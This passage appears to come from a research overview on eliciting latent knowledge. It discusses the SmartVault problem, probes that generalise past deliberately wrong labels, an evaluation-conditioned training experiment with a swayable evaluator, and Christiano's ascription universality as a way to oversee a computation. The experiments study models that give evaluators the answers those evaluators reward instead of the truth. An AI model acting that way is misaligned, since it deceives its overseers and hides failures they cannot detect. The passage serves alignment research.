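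Other researchers have gone back to using labels. Mallen and colleagues' probes often generalised correctly to prompts where the model gave Bob's wrong answers, which is some evidence against expecting the worst. However, the researchers had chosen Bob's mistakes themselves, so they could label every case, including those where the model's output differed from the truth.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to use the model's ability to simulate evaluators. During training, each prompt describes how reliable the evaluator is. When the model is used after training, the prompt describes an ideal evaluator. If the model has learned to give each evaluator the answer that evaluator would reward, it should give an evaluator who is never fooled the truth as far as the model can tell. A model that simulated this ideal evaluator perfectly would give the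 same answers as a direct translator.

In one of the two tests, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned s, a number that measured how easily the evaluator was swayed. Training used values of s between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt stated the value. When the prompt described an evaluator with s = 0, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, and the method worked in six of them and failed in the other three.

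This is an easier problem than the SmartVault's. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned more reward than accepting it, so the training data included some cases where honesty and agreement differed and honesty was rewarded. The vault's owner has no such cases for thefts that nobody can detect. The model might also treat "ideal evaluator" as meaning one who seems strict to people, which would bring back the original ambiguity.

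### All reasonable ways to ascribe beliefs

Christiano had earlier proposed a way to avoid choosing a single definition of what a computation believes. *Towards formalizing universality* considers a question-answering system A that oversees another computation C. Asking A questions reveals its beliefs. A must be better informed than C under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C. Christiano calls A "ascription universal" if it meets this requirement for every C, and lets A have more resources when C is more complex.

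For example, one could treat a chess program as trying to win and infer its beliefs about which positions are strong, or treat it as trying to play like a person and infer its beliefs about what a person would do. A has to do at least as well as both sets of beliefs. For the SmartVault, A would need to know both where the diamond is and what people would think, so nobody would have to decide which of these the predictor "really" represents.

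To make "better informed" precise, Christiano treats a set of beliefs as a function that gives an expected value for any quantity. Let E₁ be A's beliefs, E₂ the beliefs ascribed to C, and E the beliefs of whoever is judging. Then E₁ dominates E₂ if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

> E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)].

The judge continues to trust A's estimate after learning about both A's beliefs and the predictor's. Suppose the judge learns that A gives a probability of 0.1 that the diamond is in the vault, while the predictor gives 0.9. The judge should still put the probability at about 0.1. Whether A counts as universal depends on the judge, because A must know every relevant fact that the judge knows. Engineers could therefore consider a system universal while its users, who know other things, do not.

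The largest gap in the proposal is the word "reasonable", which Christiano names as its biggest source of informality. The guiding idea is that the method of ascribing beliefs should not itself do the difficult computation. K-knowledge would fail this test because it credits a state with knowing the prime factors of any number it contains. An interpretation built to fit people's answers would fail for a similar reason. A limit on computation, as in L-knowledge, could make the idea more precise, but someone would still have to choose the limit.

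Christiano himself raises a hard case, a program that simulates a room atom by atom, with two people, Alice and Bob, inside it. The simulation determines a great deal about them, but no part of it need correspond to a person. Christiano assumes for the sake of argument that some reasonable method ascribes beliefs about Alice and Bob to the program. A would then have to find a "bridging" hypothesis that connects atoms to people, and could test it by checking whether it explains other things already known about people. If the SmartVault's predictor worked this way, it would be equally unclear whether the predictor had already found the diamond among the atoms or the ascription method would have to find it.
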